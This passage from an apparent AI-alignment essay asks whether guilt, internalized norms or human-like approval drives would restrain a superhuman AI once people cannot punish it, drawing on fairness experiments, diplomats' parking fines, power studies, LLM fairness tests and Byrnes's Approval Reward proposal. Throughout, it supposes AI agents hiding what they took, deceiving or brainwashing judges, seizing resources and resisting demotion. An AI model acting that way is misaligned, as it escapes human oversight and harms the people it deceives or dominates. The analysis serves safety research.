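Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that the model is also too extreme about dictators, because it predicts that everyone will give either half or nothing. In one experiment, about 20% of people gave nothing, 20% gave half, and 60% gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt suggest that guilt may grow faster than the lead. For example, if guilt is 0.05 times the square of the lead, a dictator with $10 gives $2.50, which leaves her $5 ahead. If she had $1,000, she would give $497.50 and still be only $5 ahead. That kind of guilt could restrain an agent with an enormous amount to gain, but experiments with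 small sums can't show whether anyone has it.

### Giving when the other person cannot refuse

Fehr and Schmidt estimated how common different levels of guilt are from the offers people make in ultimatum games. Even a completely selfish person has a reason to be fairly generous, because the other person may reject a low offer. Under their assumptions, 90% of people would accept a third of the money, so someone who offers a third keeps 60% on average. Offering four-ninths, which everyone would accept, leaves only about 56%. The table compares these offers with what the same people would give in a dictator game.

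| Guilt (β) | Assumed share of people | Gives if the other can refuse | Gives if the other cannot refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 1/3 | nothing |
| 0.25 | 30% | 4/9 | nothing |
| 0.6 | 40% | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the ultimatum game, people with β = 0.25 look almost as fair as those with β = 0.6, but people with β = 0.25 keep everything when no one can refuse their offer. The last column probably understates giving, since real people in the dictator's role often give a little, but it is the relevant column for a superhuman agent, which would always be in that role.

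Competition can also stop guilt from restraining people. Fehr and Schmidt show that when several people compete for the same deal, one selfish competitor can be enough to make all the others behave selfishly, however much they care about fairness. If a fair-minded competitor holds back, the selfish one gets the deal and the inequality remains. Similarly, a superhuman agent might take from people despite feeling guilty about it if it expected an equally powerful agent to take whatever it left.

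### Brain scans and onlookers

In *Inequality signals in dorsolateral prefrontal cortex inform social preference models*, Holper, Burke and colleagues (2018) found that every adult in an anonymous task disliked having less than others, but that participants varied substantially in how they felt about having more.

Whether people object to getting more than their share may depend partly on whether they chose the split themselves. Li, Xu and Wang (2018), in *Advantageous Inequity Aversion Does Not Always Exist*, point out that the studies which found an aversion to being ahead had let people decide the allocation. People may mind taking an unfair share more than they mind receiving one. The children's game suggests this is not the whole explanation, because an experimenter set the split and some children still refused it. Adults seldom reject generous offers in an ultimatum game, but that could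 be because rejecting one also punishes the person who made it.

Brain imaging offers more direct evidence that people value others' gains. According to Caltech, Elizabeth Tricomi and her colleagues scanned the brains of 40 volunteers. They gave $50 to a randomly chosen member of each pair and nothing to the other, then showed both people possible further payments. In two brain areas that respond to rewards, the volunteers who started with $50 reacted more strongly to money for the other person than to money for themselves. Those who started with nothing reacted strongly to their own gains and hardly at all to the other person's.

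Colin Camerer, one of the researchers, thinks that the richer volunteers felt less guilty when the other person got something. This is an interpretation, because the scanner measured brain activity, not guilt. They may also have cared less about another payment because they already had $50. John O'Doherty, who led the study, said the result showed that the volunteers were doing more than applying a social rule. But adults have had decades to absorb such rules, and a rule learned in childhood could change how the brain responds to rewards.

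*Neural Correlates of Advantageous and Disadvantageous Inequity in Sharing Decisions* found activity in the insula and parts of the frontal cortex when people chose unequal splits, whether or not the split benefited them. The activity is consistent with people reacting to breaking a norm of equality, but the same areas are active in many kinds of difficult decisions.

An internal restraint should hold even when nobody is watching, but most of these studies don't test that. In the seven-society study, the other child sat across the table, and Blake and colleagues suggest that Western children may have been protecting their reputations. *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children* (McAuliffe, Blake and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment designed to separate the experimenter's influence from that of a peer who could share the treats. The title of a later study, McAuliffe, Blake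 and Warneken's *Costly Fairness in Children Is Influenced by Who Is Watching*, indicates that an audience matters.

In experiments with adults, the players are often anonymous to each other, and some still share. They can't be trying to impress the recipient, although they may care what the experimenter thinks. People therefore probably feel some discomfort at being ahead even without an audience, but it is likely to be weaker than the refusals in the children's game suggest. A superhuman agent might be able to hide what it took, and in that case any restraint that depends on being seen would not limit it.

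### Leads that people think they earned

In most of these experiments, chance determined who was ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that players would see an equal split as fair because they entered the laboratory as equals and got their roles at random. They note that what counts as a fair outcome outside the laboratory depends on the situation.

Earning a lead changed the result in *The Flexible Fairness*, where people divided money in dictator and ultimatum games after one player had outperformed the other. Both those dividing the money and those deciding whether to accept an offer gave more weight to performance when they had done better themselves, so they appealed to merit mostly when it would get them more money.

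Suppose we change the formula so that a woman who thinks she deserves to be ahead by m dollars feels guilty only about the part of her lead above m. With $10 to divide and β = 0.6, she gives $5 if m = 0, $3 if m = 4, and nothing if m = 10. She feels equally guilty about each undeserved dollar of her lead in all three cases, but she gives less when she thinks she deserves a larger lead.

An agent that beats people because it is actually better could reach the same conclusion. If it designed a cure that no human could have found, it might reasonably think it deserved more credit than anyone else. It could reason the same way about every contest it won, and feel no guilt however far ahead it was. Human winners usually have some reason to doubt that they deserve everything they win, because luck and other people helped them. An agent's talent would also be unearned in one sense, since it came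 from engineers, but people seldom feel guilty about their natural ability.

Designers could try to make the agent feel guilty about any lead, earned or not. They would then have to accept that it might hold back from useful work to avoid outshining people, or refuse something that would benefit everyone because it would gain more than they would. Such a refusal would deprive people of the benefit too, just as a child who pulls the red handle on a 4–1 split leaves the other child with nothing.

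### Reluctance to reverse ranks

People's dislike of inequality can also conflict with their respect for an existing order. Xie, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Rank reversal aversion inhibits redistribution across societies*, asked people to accept or reject transfers of money from a richer person to a poorer one. Adults in several cultures were twice as likely to reject a transfer if it would have made the poorer person the richer of the two.

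Suppose one man has $4 and another has $1. Moving $1 from the richer man to the poorer leaves them with $3 and $2, and moving $2 leaves them with $2 and $3. Either transfer reduces the gap from $3 to $1, so someone who cares only about inequality should like both equally. A person with rank-reversal aversion may accept the first but reject the second, even though rejecting it leaves the gap at $3.

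The aversion was exceptionally strong among nomadic Tibetan herders, who had little contact with markets. In children, it appeared between the ages of six and seven, about two years after they began to dislike inequality. The Inquirer's *Let them be equal, but not too equal* reports that the researchers inferred from the later age that children learn the aversion. They also speculated that stable ranks reduce violence within a group, as pecking orders do among some animals.

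Participants in that game decided about other people's ranks. Kim, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Self-interest overrides rank-reversal aversion in resource distribution*, gave 55 people a version that included their own ranks. They were reluctant to reverse ranks only when their own stayed the same. When a transfer changed their rank, they tended to act according to their new position. *Rank reversal aversion and fairness in hierarchies* proposes that the aversion also depends on whether people think the hierarchy is fair.

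If a superhuman agent had this aversion, the effect would depend on the agent's starting rank. An agent that began as people's subordinate might be reluctant to overtake them. Once it was on top, the same aversion would make it reluctant to step down, and people might be less willing to demote it for the same reason. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that even the reluctance to overtake people would be weak in an agent that behaved like a person, since it would be choosing its own promotion.

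### Language models as dividers and judges

Researchers have begun to run similar tests on language models. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) had Google's Gemma play the ultimatum game and estimated its aversion to being behind (α) at about 0.454 and its aversion to being ahead (β) at about 0.542. People usually show the opposite pattern, minding being behind more than being ahead. A β above 1/2 also implies that Gemma would give away half even if the other player could not refuse.

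There are reasons to be cautious about these estimates. The study reports that Gemma accepted any positive offer, but under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a player with α = 0.454 should reject offers below about 24% of the money. The estimated α therefore doesn't match Gemma's behavior, which implies an α of 0. In the ultimatum game, a player may also make a generous offer to avoid rejection, so offers alone are weak evidence of guilt.

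*Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025) used five models as judges of other players. In each of 60 rounds, one player proposed how to split $30 with another. The model could accept the split and keep its own $10, or pay part of that $10 to cancel the proposer's earnings. Several of the models punished unfair splits at rates close to those of people. This shows some sensitivity to unfairness between others, but the models never had to give up a lead of their own.

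A third study points in the other direction. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) asked models to choose among ways of dividing goods. In one problem, people chose the equal division more often than any other, in 32.6% of responses. GPT-4o chose it once in 100 attempts, and the other models never chose it. The models generally preferred efficient divisions, in which the total benefit was larger. This held in two problems where the gap between the best-off and worst-off recipients was much wider.

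These results may conflict because the tasks differed. A model can favor generous offers in a bargaining game and efficiency in a planning problem. More importantly, all three studies measure stated preferences, or what a model says it would choose in an imagined situation. A model that writes "punish" loses no money it could have spent. A test of enacted preferences would give a model control of something it uses, such as computing time for its own task, and let it take more at another system's expense. The model should also have no sign that it is being tested, because its training data includes a great deal of writing about these games and it may reproduce the answer people consider fair.

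We would still learn more from such a test about a model's habits than about how it would behave with real power. Developers train models to be helpful and fair in conversation, so a model may answer generously without any lasting dislike of being ahead. All three studies also date from 2025, and newer models may respond differently.

### From candy to rank

The experiments show that some people will give up goods to avoid having more than others. That they feel the same about power or respect is largely an inference. The direct evidence about respect is less encouraging, since most people in Anderson and Hildreth's survey preferred others to have less of it when their own status stayed the same. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, someone who enjoys being ahead has a negative β. Fehr and Schmidt believed such people exist and left them out only because they would hardly affect the results of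 the paper's games. The same person could have a positive β for money and a negative one for status.

Status is also harder to give away than money. A scientist can share the credit for a discovery, much as a dictator shares $10, and β > 1/2 might be enough to make her do it. But if people admire her for being more intelligent than they are, she can't give some of that intelligence to a colleague. She could reduce her lead only by hiding her ability or doing worse work. Like throwing away treats, that would require a β above 1.

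Even with goods, guilt of this kind discourages taking from others more than it discourages acquiring new wealth. Taking a dollar from someone puts the taker two dollars further ahead and is worth 1 − 2β, which is negative when β > 1/2. Finding a dollar that nobody else would have had is worth 1 − β, which is positive for every β the model allows. A very guilty agent would therefore keep acquiring new wealth, but would share it afterward.

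Sharing can itself bring status, as it did among the Ju/'hoansi. If an agent felt guilty only about having more goods than people have, it could divide everything equally with them, enjoy their gratitude, and still make all the important decisions.

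## Diplomats without parking fines, and humility without enforcement

Diplomats at the United Nations in New York spent years under parking laws that nobody could enforce against them, so they are a better test of whether an internal restraint lasts than a child who restrains herself for a few minutes at a table with two trays. Some may have obeyed because of norm internalization, which means coming to follow a rule for its own sake, without expecting reward or punishment. An internalized norm adds to g, the inner discomfort of breaking the rule, in the inequality b > pL + c + g.

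### 150,000 unpaid tickets

The city could ticket a car with diplomatic plates, but immunity protected the owner from any penalty for not paying. Between November 1997 and the end of 2002, diplomats left more than 150,000 tickets unpaid, totaling over $18 million in fines. The most common offense was stopping in a loading zone, which usually meant blocking someone's driveway or business entrance.

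Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, compared the unpaid parking tickets of diplomats from 149 countries. The table gives the yearly number per diplomat for some of those countries, before and after New York gained a way to punish offenders.

| Country | Before enforcement | After enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 249.4 | 0.15 |
| Egypt | 141.4 | 0.33 |
| Nigeria | 59.4 | 0.44 |
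| Italy | 14.8 | 0.80 |
| Russia | 2.1 | 0.03 |
| Germany | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Norway | 0.0 | 0.00 |

Diplomats from countries that experts and investors rated more corrupt generally had more unpaid tickets. Adjusting for mission size, Fisman and Miguel estimate that a country with Norway's corruption score would have about 80% fewer unpaid tickets than one with Nigeria's. But the relationship is loose, with a simple correlation of only 0.18 between corruption and tickets per diplomat. Kuwait had the worst record despite a fairly good corruption score, while Colombia and Ecuador had poor scores and no unpaid tickets.

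Money does not seem to explain the pattern, since it remained when the researchers controlled for national income and government salaries. Official business does not seem to explain it either, since diplomats from more corrupt countries also parked illegally more often late at night, far from the UN, and in front of fire hydrants.

In October 2002, the State Department let New York City take the diplomatic plates off any vehicle with three or more unpaid tickets. Unpaid violations fell by more than 98%. They fell by a similar proportion among diplomats from more and less corrupt countries, so norms from home still affected the few violations that remained. But the threat of losing their plates had a far larger effect on diplomats' behavior than a difference in corruption scores as large as that between Nigeria and Norway.

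### More tickets the longer they stayed

Fisman and Miguel also followed individual diplomats during their time in New York and found that violations rose the longer they stayed. If diplomats had gradually adopted American habits of obeying parking laws, those from corrupt countries should have committed fewer violations over time. The paper's text gives the rise as 8.4% for each additional month, but the analysis used the logarithm of months, which implies a rise of only about 6% each time a diplomat's stay doubled.

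Violations rose proportionally faster with length of stay among diplomats from less corrupt countries. Fisman and Miguel estimate that doubling the length of stay raised violations by about 11% for a country with Norway's corruption score and about 4% for one with Nigeria's. Almost all of the increase among diplomats from less corrupt countries came before enforcement began. Fisman and Miguel conclude that living without enforcement partly eroded the norms these diplomats brought with them.

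That conclusion is tentative, partly because diplomats from less corrupt countries started with very few violations, so a large proportional rise could mean only a handful of tickets. When the researchers compared each diplomat only with their own earlier record, the difference between more and less corrupt countries was no longer statistically significant, so some of it may reflect which diplomats stayed longest.

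### Whether the diplomats had internalized the rule

A Norwegian diplomat might have parked legally because she thought it wrong to block a driveway, or because she expected trouble from her own foreign ministry. Fisman and Miguel found little sign of such trouble. They searched 504 European news outlets and found only 25 stories about diplomats' parking in New York during the study period, most of them about the general problem. Diplomats with many early violations did not leave sooner. A former city commissioner for the UN told the researchers that missions rarely, if ever, punished their staff over tickets.

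Fisman and Miguel acknowledge that this evidence isn't conclusive. If diplomats avoided tickets because they feared punishment at home, there would be few offenders to punish and few stories to print. The evidence also does little to rule out pressure from colleagues in the same office, who could make an offender uncomfortable without sending her home. Countries that received American economic aid had about half as many violations as similar countries without it. Fisman and Miguel attribute this to goodwill toward the United States, but a government that depended on aid might also have told its diplomats to behave.

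The study therefore shows that many people obey a rule for years when the law can't punish them, but not how many would have obeyed if their colleagues and employers hadn't cared either.

### Why parking tells us little about power

An illegal parking space is worth little, so b in the inequality is small and mild discomfort is enough to keep someone honest. The same discomfort might not stop her from taking control of a government. Illegal parking also doesn't weaken those who might punish the next offense, whereas each of a dictator's power grabs makes his colleagues less able to resist another.

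Diplomats also remained ordinary employees in most respects, with superiors, careers to protect, and peers at other missions. Their immunity ended when they went home. Probably few of them saw parking as a way to gain admiration or make others obey.

Someone may think parking laws are trivial and break them constantly but still be horrified by the idea of imprisoning a rival. The Egyptian diplomats' tickets and the Norwegians' clean record are therefore both weak evidence of whether they would have abused greater power.

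### How a rule becomes a motive

Gintis (2004), in *The genetic side of gene-culture coevolution*, defines an internal norm as one that people enforce partly on themselves, through shame, guilt and loss of self-esteem. He notes that most people can internalize norms, but some "so-called sociopaths" have little or no capacity to do so. *The interplay of social identity and norm psychology* describes how norms, starting in early childhood, become part of a person's identity and are then very hard to change.

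*How we learn social norms* proposes that people may store a new norm in any of three ways. They may add it to their moral values. They may remember it as what most people do, which matters most to those who get their sense of identity from a group. Or they may keep it as a default for when they don't know what else to do.

These would probably last for different lengths of time. A diplomat who thinks double-parking is wrong has a reason to avoid it anywhere. If she avoids it because people in Oslo do, she may start double-parking after a year among colleagues who park wherever they like. A default would be weaker still, since she would drop it as soon as she saw a better option.

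### Why selection might favor internalization

Following a rule when nobody is watching seems to be a disadvantage, because a selfish person could take the benefit without the sacrifice. Gavrilets and Richerson (2017), in *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization*, used computer simulations to study how the capacity to internalize norms could evolve anyway. Individuals in their model could join group projects and punish those who did not. At first they cared only about material payoffs, but some later inherited a tendency to value the norm itself.

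This tendency evolved under a wide range of conditions, and cooperation became "instinctive". It evolved much more easily when groups encouraged members to punish free riders; encouraging them only to take part was not effective. Kido and Takezawa, in *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity*, similarly found that norms that put punishment ahead of cooperation led to internalization. If these models are right, internal restraints evolved partly because external ones existed. Automatic obedience spares a person the punishments that a calculating person incurs by misjudging the risk.

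In Gavrilets and Richerson's model, most individuals ended up internalizing norms to an intermediate degree. A few were "oversocialized" and would make extreme sacrifices for the group, while others were "undersocialized" and ignored norms completely.

A formula from a later version of the model shows what an intermediate level means. Let η (eta), a number from 0 to 1, be how far a person has internalized a norm, and let v be the greatest satisfaction she can get from following it. Leaving out the effects of rank, the value of an action to her is

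(1 − η) × material payoff + vη if she follows the norm

Suppose that following the norm leaves her materially worse off by k. She follows it only if vη is at least (1 − η)k, which means

η ≥ k/(k + v)

With v = 1, she needs an η of 0.5 to give up a gain of 1, but 0.9 to give up a gain of 9 and 0.99 to give up a gain of 99. Only someone with η = 1 would follow the norm whatever she could gain by breaking it. Punishment reduces k, so a modest η may be enough only while others can punish her.

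### Norms among those who never lose

That formula comes from *Cooperation, social norm internalization, and hierarchical societies* (Lozano, Gavrilets and Sánchez, 2020), which added competition for rank. In each round, members of a group of eight could contribute to a common project, and then pairs fought over what each had received. The higher-ranked fighter won 90% of the time. The winner took the loser's share and rose by one point, while the loser fell by one.

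When scores could rise without limit, early winners kept winning. The top half of the population stopped contributing and lived off the bottom half, who contributed because they had no better way to get anything. The norm hardly spread. Some low-ranked individuals internalized it, but they had so little that they almost never reproduced.

When Lozano and colleagues limited scores to a range from 0 to 8, individuals moved up and down the hierarchy. The average η rose to about 0.4, and between 70% and 90% of individuals contributed. They suggest that time at the bottom works like a punishment because it gives individuals a reason to cooperate. The norm spread less in groups of 24.

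The model covers inheritance over many generations and holds η fixed for life, so it can't show whether a person who has already internalized a norm would lose it after reaching the top. It does suggest that selection among competitors would be unlikely to produce internal restraint in a line of agents that never lost a contest. Designers would have to build the restraint in or copy it from humans, whose ancestors did sometimes lose.

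### Modesty after people settle down

Norms of humility bear more directly on status competition than parking rules do. The Ju/'hoansi, whose hunters belittled one another's kills, began living in permanent villages in the later twentieth century, and some acquired cattle or cash. If they had fully internalized modesty and sharing, these norms should have survived even as they became harder to enforce.

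The norms survived for a while, but the criticism that Wiessner recorded also continued, so it is hard to tell whether anyone would have remained modest without it. The individual cases suggest that people were responding to outside pressure. The cattle owner shared his meat only after people accused him, and the ageing village leader hid his tea and sugar. People who hide a luxury probably still recognize the rule against it, but they seem to worry more about their neighbors' reaction than about their own conscience.

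The archaeologist John Yellen, who mapped Ju/'hoansi camps over many years, saw a similar change in how people lived. In the older camps, huts stood close together around a shared space, where everyone could see what everyone else had. As people acquired goats and bought goods, they built their huts farther apart, moved their hearths indoors and kept possessions in trunks, often locked. Some people apparently no longer wanted to share, and locked their trunks because neighbors still felt entitled to ask for what was inside.

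Wiessner also studied the Enga, who farm in the highlands of Papua New Guinea. After the sweet potato reached them a few centuries ago, they could raise many more pigs, and ambitious men began to organize large exchanges of pigs between clans. A successful organizer, or big man, could display his success openly, unlike a Ju/'hoan hunter. But he still had to give the pigs away, because his reputation and following depended on it. Generosity can therefore last without modesty when it brings status. Such generosity is poor evidence of internal restraint, since a big man who no longer needed supporters would have less reason to give.

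Singh, Wrangham and Glowacki (2017), in *Self-Interest and the Design of Rules*, propose that a society's rules largely reflect who can enforce them. On this view, a rule against boasting protects ordinary members of a band, and it lasts as long as they can make a proud man uncomfortable. Once he controls cattle or jobs they need, they have more to lose by mocking him, and he may be able to promote a rule of deference instead. The next generation would then grow up with the new rule, so a humility norm could disappear even if everyone who had learned it as a child kept it for life.

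### Students who broke their own rule

Historical changes like these affect many things at once. Experiments can assign power at random, although the power is small and brief. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) gave some students control over other students' pay. The other students had no say, and everyone remained anonymous.

In the first experiment, the researchers appointed 162 leaders, who each made one decision. A leader could keep a default split, choose a more equal one, or take an antisocial option that gave the leader 50 extra points and took 60 from the followers. Some leaders had three followers instead of one, and some had a fourth option that gave them 150 points and took 180.

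| Leader's situation | Estimated chance of an antisocial choice |
|---|---|
| One follower, three options | 39% |
| Three followers, three options | 61% |
| One follower, four options | 59% |
| Three followers, four options | 78% |

In the second experiment, the researchers first asked students what a responsible leader should do. Only about 3% picked the antisocial option, and the researchers told everyone the result. They then had 168 leaders make 15 decisions each. Seventy-two of them, chosen at random, got two extra followers after the fifth decision and could also choose the fourth option after the tenth.

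Most leaders broke the rule they had just endorsed. Among those who had not picked the antisocial option in the poll, 47% of the low-power leaders never chose it in the last ten rounds, compared with 19% of the high-power leaders. As the high-power leaders gained power, their estimated chance of choosing an antisocial option in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20% to 25% and then to 39%, while it stayed at about 14% for the others. Students who scored higher on a test of honesty made fewer antisocial choices at the start, but the effect of more power was not measurably weaker for them.

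The two groups differed in more than power. In the second experiment, a leader who took the antisocial option got 150 points whether they had one follower or three, but a lone follower was left with 10 points, while each of three followers kept 50. Leaders with three followers therefore did less harm to each person, which may have made the choice feel more acceptable. The fourth option also tripled what a leader could gain. By the formula for η, some people would give in to a larger temptation even if power had no effect on their character.

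No follower could retaliate in either group, so the experiment shows how well internal restraint works when p is zero throughout, not what happens when punishment ends. About half the low-power leaders kept to the rule they had stated for all ten rounds, and far fewer did when the gains were larger, so stating a norm was evidently a poor sign of having internalized it.

A later experiment with a similar design, *Does power corrupt the mind?*, partly supports the earlier findings. Leaders with more options behaved more selfishly. Having more followers made leaders' moral reasoning less principled, but there was only suggestive evidence that this made them more selfish. The researchers recruited 445 business undergraduates, according to a summary of the same title by the business school CEIBS. Two sets of experiments therefore support the effect of having more options, though both used business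 students playing for modest sums.

### When power makes people behave better

Other research suggests that the effect of power depends on a person's moral identity, which is how important being a moral person is to their sense of self. In a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment, DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012, *Does power corrupt or enable?*) found that feeling powerful went with more selfish behavior only in people with a weak moral identity. People with a strong one were less selfish when they felt powerful.

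This seems to conflict with Bendahan and colleagues' result for honesty, but the two studies measured different traits and different kinds of power. Bendahan and colleagues criticize much earlier research for asking people to imagine or remember having power. Feeling powerful for a few minutes may affect someone differently from controlling another person's pay. But their own second experiment gave extra power to only 72 people, too few to rule out a moderate protective effect of honesty.

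Respect may matter as well. In *The destructive nature of power without status*, Fast, Halevy and Galinsky (2012) assigned 213 undergraduates to be either an "Idea Producer" or a "Worker". The researchers said that other students admired Idea Producers and looked down on Workers. Each participant chose tasks that a partner would have to complete to enter a $50 drawing. An annoyed partner could remove the participant from the drawing in the low-power condition, but could do nothing in the high-power condition.

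The list included five demeaning tasks, such as barking like a dog. Powerful Workers chose an average of 1.12 of these, compared with 0.67 for powerful Idea Producers. Among participants whose partners could retaliate, the role made no significant difference. Removing the threat of retaliation seems to have made people crueler only when they also lacked others' respect.

This result would be worrying if it were reliable, because an agent that wants status might find that people fear it but do not admire it. But it comes from one experiment, with modest statistical evidence for the combined effect of power and status (p = 0.03). Even if the true effect is as large as the measured one, a repeat with the same number of people would find a significant difference between the two powerful groups only slightly more than half the time.

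More recent work is more encouraging. *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025) found that giving people power made them more helpful than giving them status did. It focused on help that could not improve the helper's status, so the powerful participants were not simply trying to win respect.

In *Interpersonal Power*, a review of earlier research, Sturm and Antonakis (2015) point out that the effects of power are not always negative and that power frees people to express themselves. That would explain much of the disagreement. If power mostly lets people act on motives they already have, a group of generous students will become kinder and a group of selfish ones greedier. The mix of motives would then matter more as external restraints weakened, which the study of leaders' deaths also suggested. But none of these experiments gave anyone lasting power,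 so they can't show whether a generous person stays generous after years of it.

### Three things that can happen when enforcement ends

When people stop enforcing a norm, it may hold because those who learned it now care about it. It may instead fade because the inner discomfort of breaking it needs occasional reinforcement, as the pessimist in Byrnes's argument about pride and being caught believes. Or people may have followed it only to avoid punishment.

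All three look alike while enforcement lasts. Afterward, they should differ in how quickly behavior changes:

| What to observe | Norm holds | Norm fades | Only compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret behavior while enforcement lasts | people mostly obey | people mostly obey | people break the rule |
| Just after people learn that enforcement has ended | little change | little change | sharp rise in violations |
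| The same people years later | little change | gradual rise | violations still common |

The diplomats' behavior fits each pattern in part. Unpaid tickets fell by more than 98% when the city began taking plates, which shows that most of the later good behavior was compliance. The norm seems to have held among diplomats from countries with hardly any unpaid tickets. It seems to have faded among diplomats from other fairly uncorrupt countries, whose unpaid tickets gradually rose, but Fisman and Miguel mention another possibility. New arrivals may have been unsure what they could get away with and grown bolder as they found out. In that case, they were complying all along, with a mistaken idea of p.

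An experiment could separate the two explanations by telling a random half of new arrivals, on their first day, that nobody would make them pay parking fines. If the informed half started parking illegally at once, the slow rise in violations among the others would be due to learning that fines weren't enforced. If both halves started with few violations and the number rose at the same rate, their norms would be fading. The study would have to follow the same people, since otherwise a change in who stayed could be mistaken for a change in individual behavior.

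Ending the fines would leave other pressures in place. *Proximate and ultimate drivers of norms and norm change* (Alger, Gavrilets and Durkee, 2024) distinguishes personal norms from material payoffs, the disapproval of peers, the wish to conform, and obedience to authority. A good test would vary these pressures one at a time. Researchers could hide a person's choices from her colleagues to remove their disapproval, or tell her that most of them break the rule, which would turn her wish to conform against it. Only her behavior after all the other pressures were removed would show how strong her personal norm was. Nobody could run such a test on a head of state, and a result for parking might not apply to a larger temptation.

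The researchers might also have to wait a long time to see a norm fail. Suppose breaking a norm is worth b = 10 to someone, her discomfort at doing so starts at g = 12, and nothing else restrains her. If the discomfort weakens by 5% a year, she keeps the norm for three years and breaks it in the fourth, so researchers who watched her for only two years would conclude that the norm holds. If it weakens by only 1% a year, she keeps the norm for about 18 years. A human official might well retire before then, but an agent that did not age would still be in power.

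## A proposed AI with human approval drives

If designers wanted an AI to behave well after people could no longer punish it, they would have to choose its motives with that in mind. Steven Byrnes tries to do so in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. He imagines engineers who have built a brain-like AGI that lies and cheats whenever it helps. They ask him what code to write instead, with other teams at most a year or two behind them.

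Byrnes's answer concerns the reward function, the part of the program that scores events as good or bad and so shapes what the AI learns to want. People also have innate rewards, which make pain feel bad and food feel good when they are hungry. He thinks that a few such rewards produce the human social drives he starts from, and that engineers could write modified versions of them into an AI. His claim about the brain is a hypothesis, and as far as he knows, nobody has yet found some of the groups of cells it requires.

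### Sympathy and approval

Byrnes describes four social rewards, which differ in whether the other person seems like a friend or an enemy and whether that person's feelings are about oneself.

| | How the other person feels in general | How the other person feels about oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Friend or idol | Sympathy Reward: their happiness feels good | Approval Reward: their liking or admiration feels good |
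| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: their suffering feels good | Provocation Reward: annoying them feels good |

He would leave out the two rewards for enemies by making the AI treat everyone it cares about as a friend. But he suspects that an AI that has never felt spite might be worse at sensing other people's feelings, so it might need a little spite, perhaps only during training. A commenter on the proposal argued that whatever leads an agent to form alliances will probably lead it to make enemies too.

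Sympathy Reward would be dangerous by itself. An agent that only wanted people to feel pleasure might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin. Approval Reward is meant to prevent this. Most people would be appalled by such a plan, so an agent that took pride in respecting their wishes would reject it. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes uses Approval Reward to explain why people do not always behave like ruthless power-seekers.

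### Status-seeking and pride from one reward

*Social drives 2* (Byrnes, 2025) explains how Approval Reward works. If a friend's good opinion feels good, a person will want credit for helping and will avoid blame. She will also want prestige, meaning to be admired, and will follow the norms of people she looks up to, as a 13-year-old copies 17-year-olds and ignores 40-year-olds.

Pride lets a person enjoy a little approval immediately by imagining how she would look to someone she admires. Byrnes guesses that some people do this 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing. He noticed himself doing it when he wondered why he rereads his own blog posts after someone important to him has praised them. He decided that he was imagining that person reading each paragraph and liking it.

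Some writers think people follow norms and help others only to gain prestige. Byrnes thinks pleasing someone can be rewarding in itself. Suppose a man brings his friend Zoe good news. On the prestige theory, he wants her to admire him more in the future. On Byrnes's theory, he enjoys her being happy with him now, and her later admiration is a side effect. Byrnes calls this a minor dispute because both theories predict much the same behavior. But they might predict different behavior in an agent with enough power. An agent that wanted Zoe's lasting admiration would have a reason to alter her brain, while one that wanted to see her pleased with it now would have a reason to make up good news.

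Byrnes would prefer an AI without status-seeking, teenage angst or bloodlust. Engineers could leave out the wish to be feared, which he thinks has its own brain circuit. But removing Approval Reward would remove both the wish for prestige and pride in being honest. He believes sociopaths have little or no Approval Reward, and they are a poor model for an AI. Designers would therefore have to keep Approval Reward and influence what the agent learns from it.

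### An imagined judge

In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026), Byrnes describes how pride could stop an agent from deceiving the people whose approval it wants. (IDA is a proposed AI training method that Byrnes does not expect to work.) He builds on a comparison by Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher. An agent that wants a high score from a human judge may deceive or brainwash the judge. If the judge instead evaluated each plan before the agent acted on it, he would reject a plan to brainwash him.

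No real person could evaluate millions of plans a year, but Byrnes thinks people judge their own plans by imagining how someone they admire would react. Suppose Alex greatly admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex could impress Hugh by tricking him into thinking Alex is honest. But when Alex considers the trick, he imagines Hugh's reaction to it, and the plan immediately seems shameful. Alex may reject it even if he is sure that Hugh would never find out.

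Byrnes acknowledges that Alex might go ahead anyway if he had strong enough reasons. This matters more as the agent gains power. In the inequality b > pL + c + g, the imagined judge contributes to g. If a small lie would bring an agent admiration worth 3, and imagining Hugh's disgust feels as bad as losing 10, the agent stays honest. Brainwashing a million people might bring it admiration worth 1,000, and the imagined disgust would then have to exceed 1,000 to stop it. This would horrify Hugh far more than a lie would, but human horror does not usually grow in proportion to the number of victims. The judge would be more reliable if the agent's desire for admiration leveled off, so that a million worshippers were worth little more to it than a few sincere friends.

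The imagined judge may also be wrong, either because Alex's idea of Hugh differs from the real Hugh or because Hugh wouldn't understand some of the plans. If an AI considered a new kind of nanotechnology, an imagined human who had never heard of it could not tell whether it was safe. One commenter suggested rewarding the AI for explaining its ideas in a way the simulated human could understand. That might help with honest plans, but an agent that wanted approval could slant the explanation.

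### Byrnes argues with himself

In *Notes on technical alignment*, Byrnes presents the main worry as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist points out that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures himself being caught and feeling ashamed, because getting caught is at least slightly plausible. A very powerful AI could think of lies that nobody could possibly detect, and then it would have no such picture to deter it. The pessimist concludes that Approval Reward can produce cooperation among people of similar power, who can catch and shame one another, but cannot make a superintelligence kind to humans. The earlier example of an agent that brainwashes its admirers also comes from the pessimist.

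The optimist replies that some pride does not aim at any future result. People can care how Jesus or a cartoon character would judge them. They cannot brainwash a cartoon character into approving of them, because he does not exist. The pessimist points out that some people write stories in which their favorite character compliments them, and the optimist dismisses this as rare.

An AI that enjoyed imagined approval could learn to imagine a more flattering judge. This objection is stronger than optimists about the proposal allow. People do something similar, though perhaps rarely, when they persuade themselves that a dead parent would have understood. If the AI can revise the judge whenever a verdict is inconvenient, the judge does not restrain it much.

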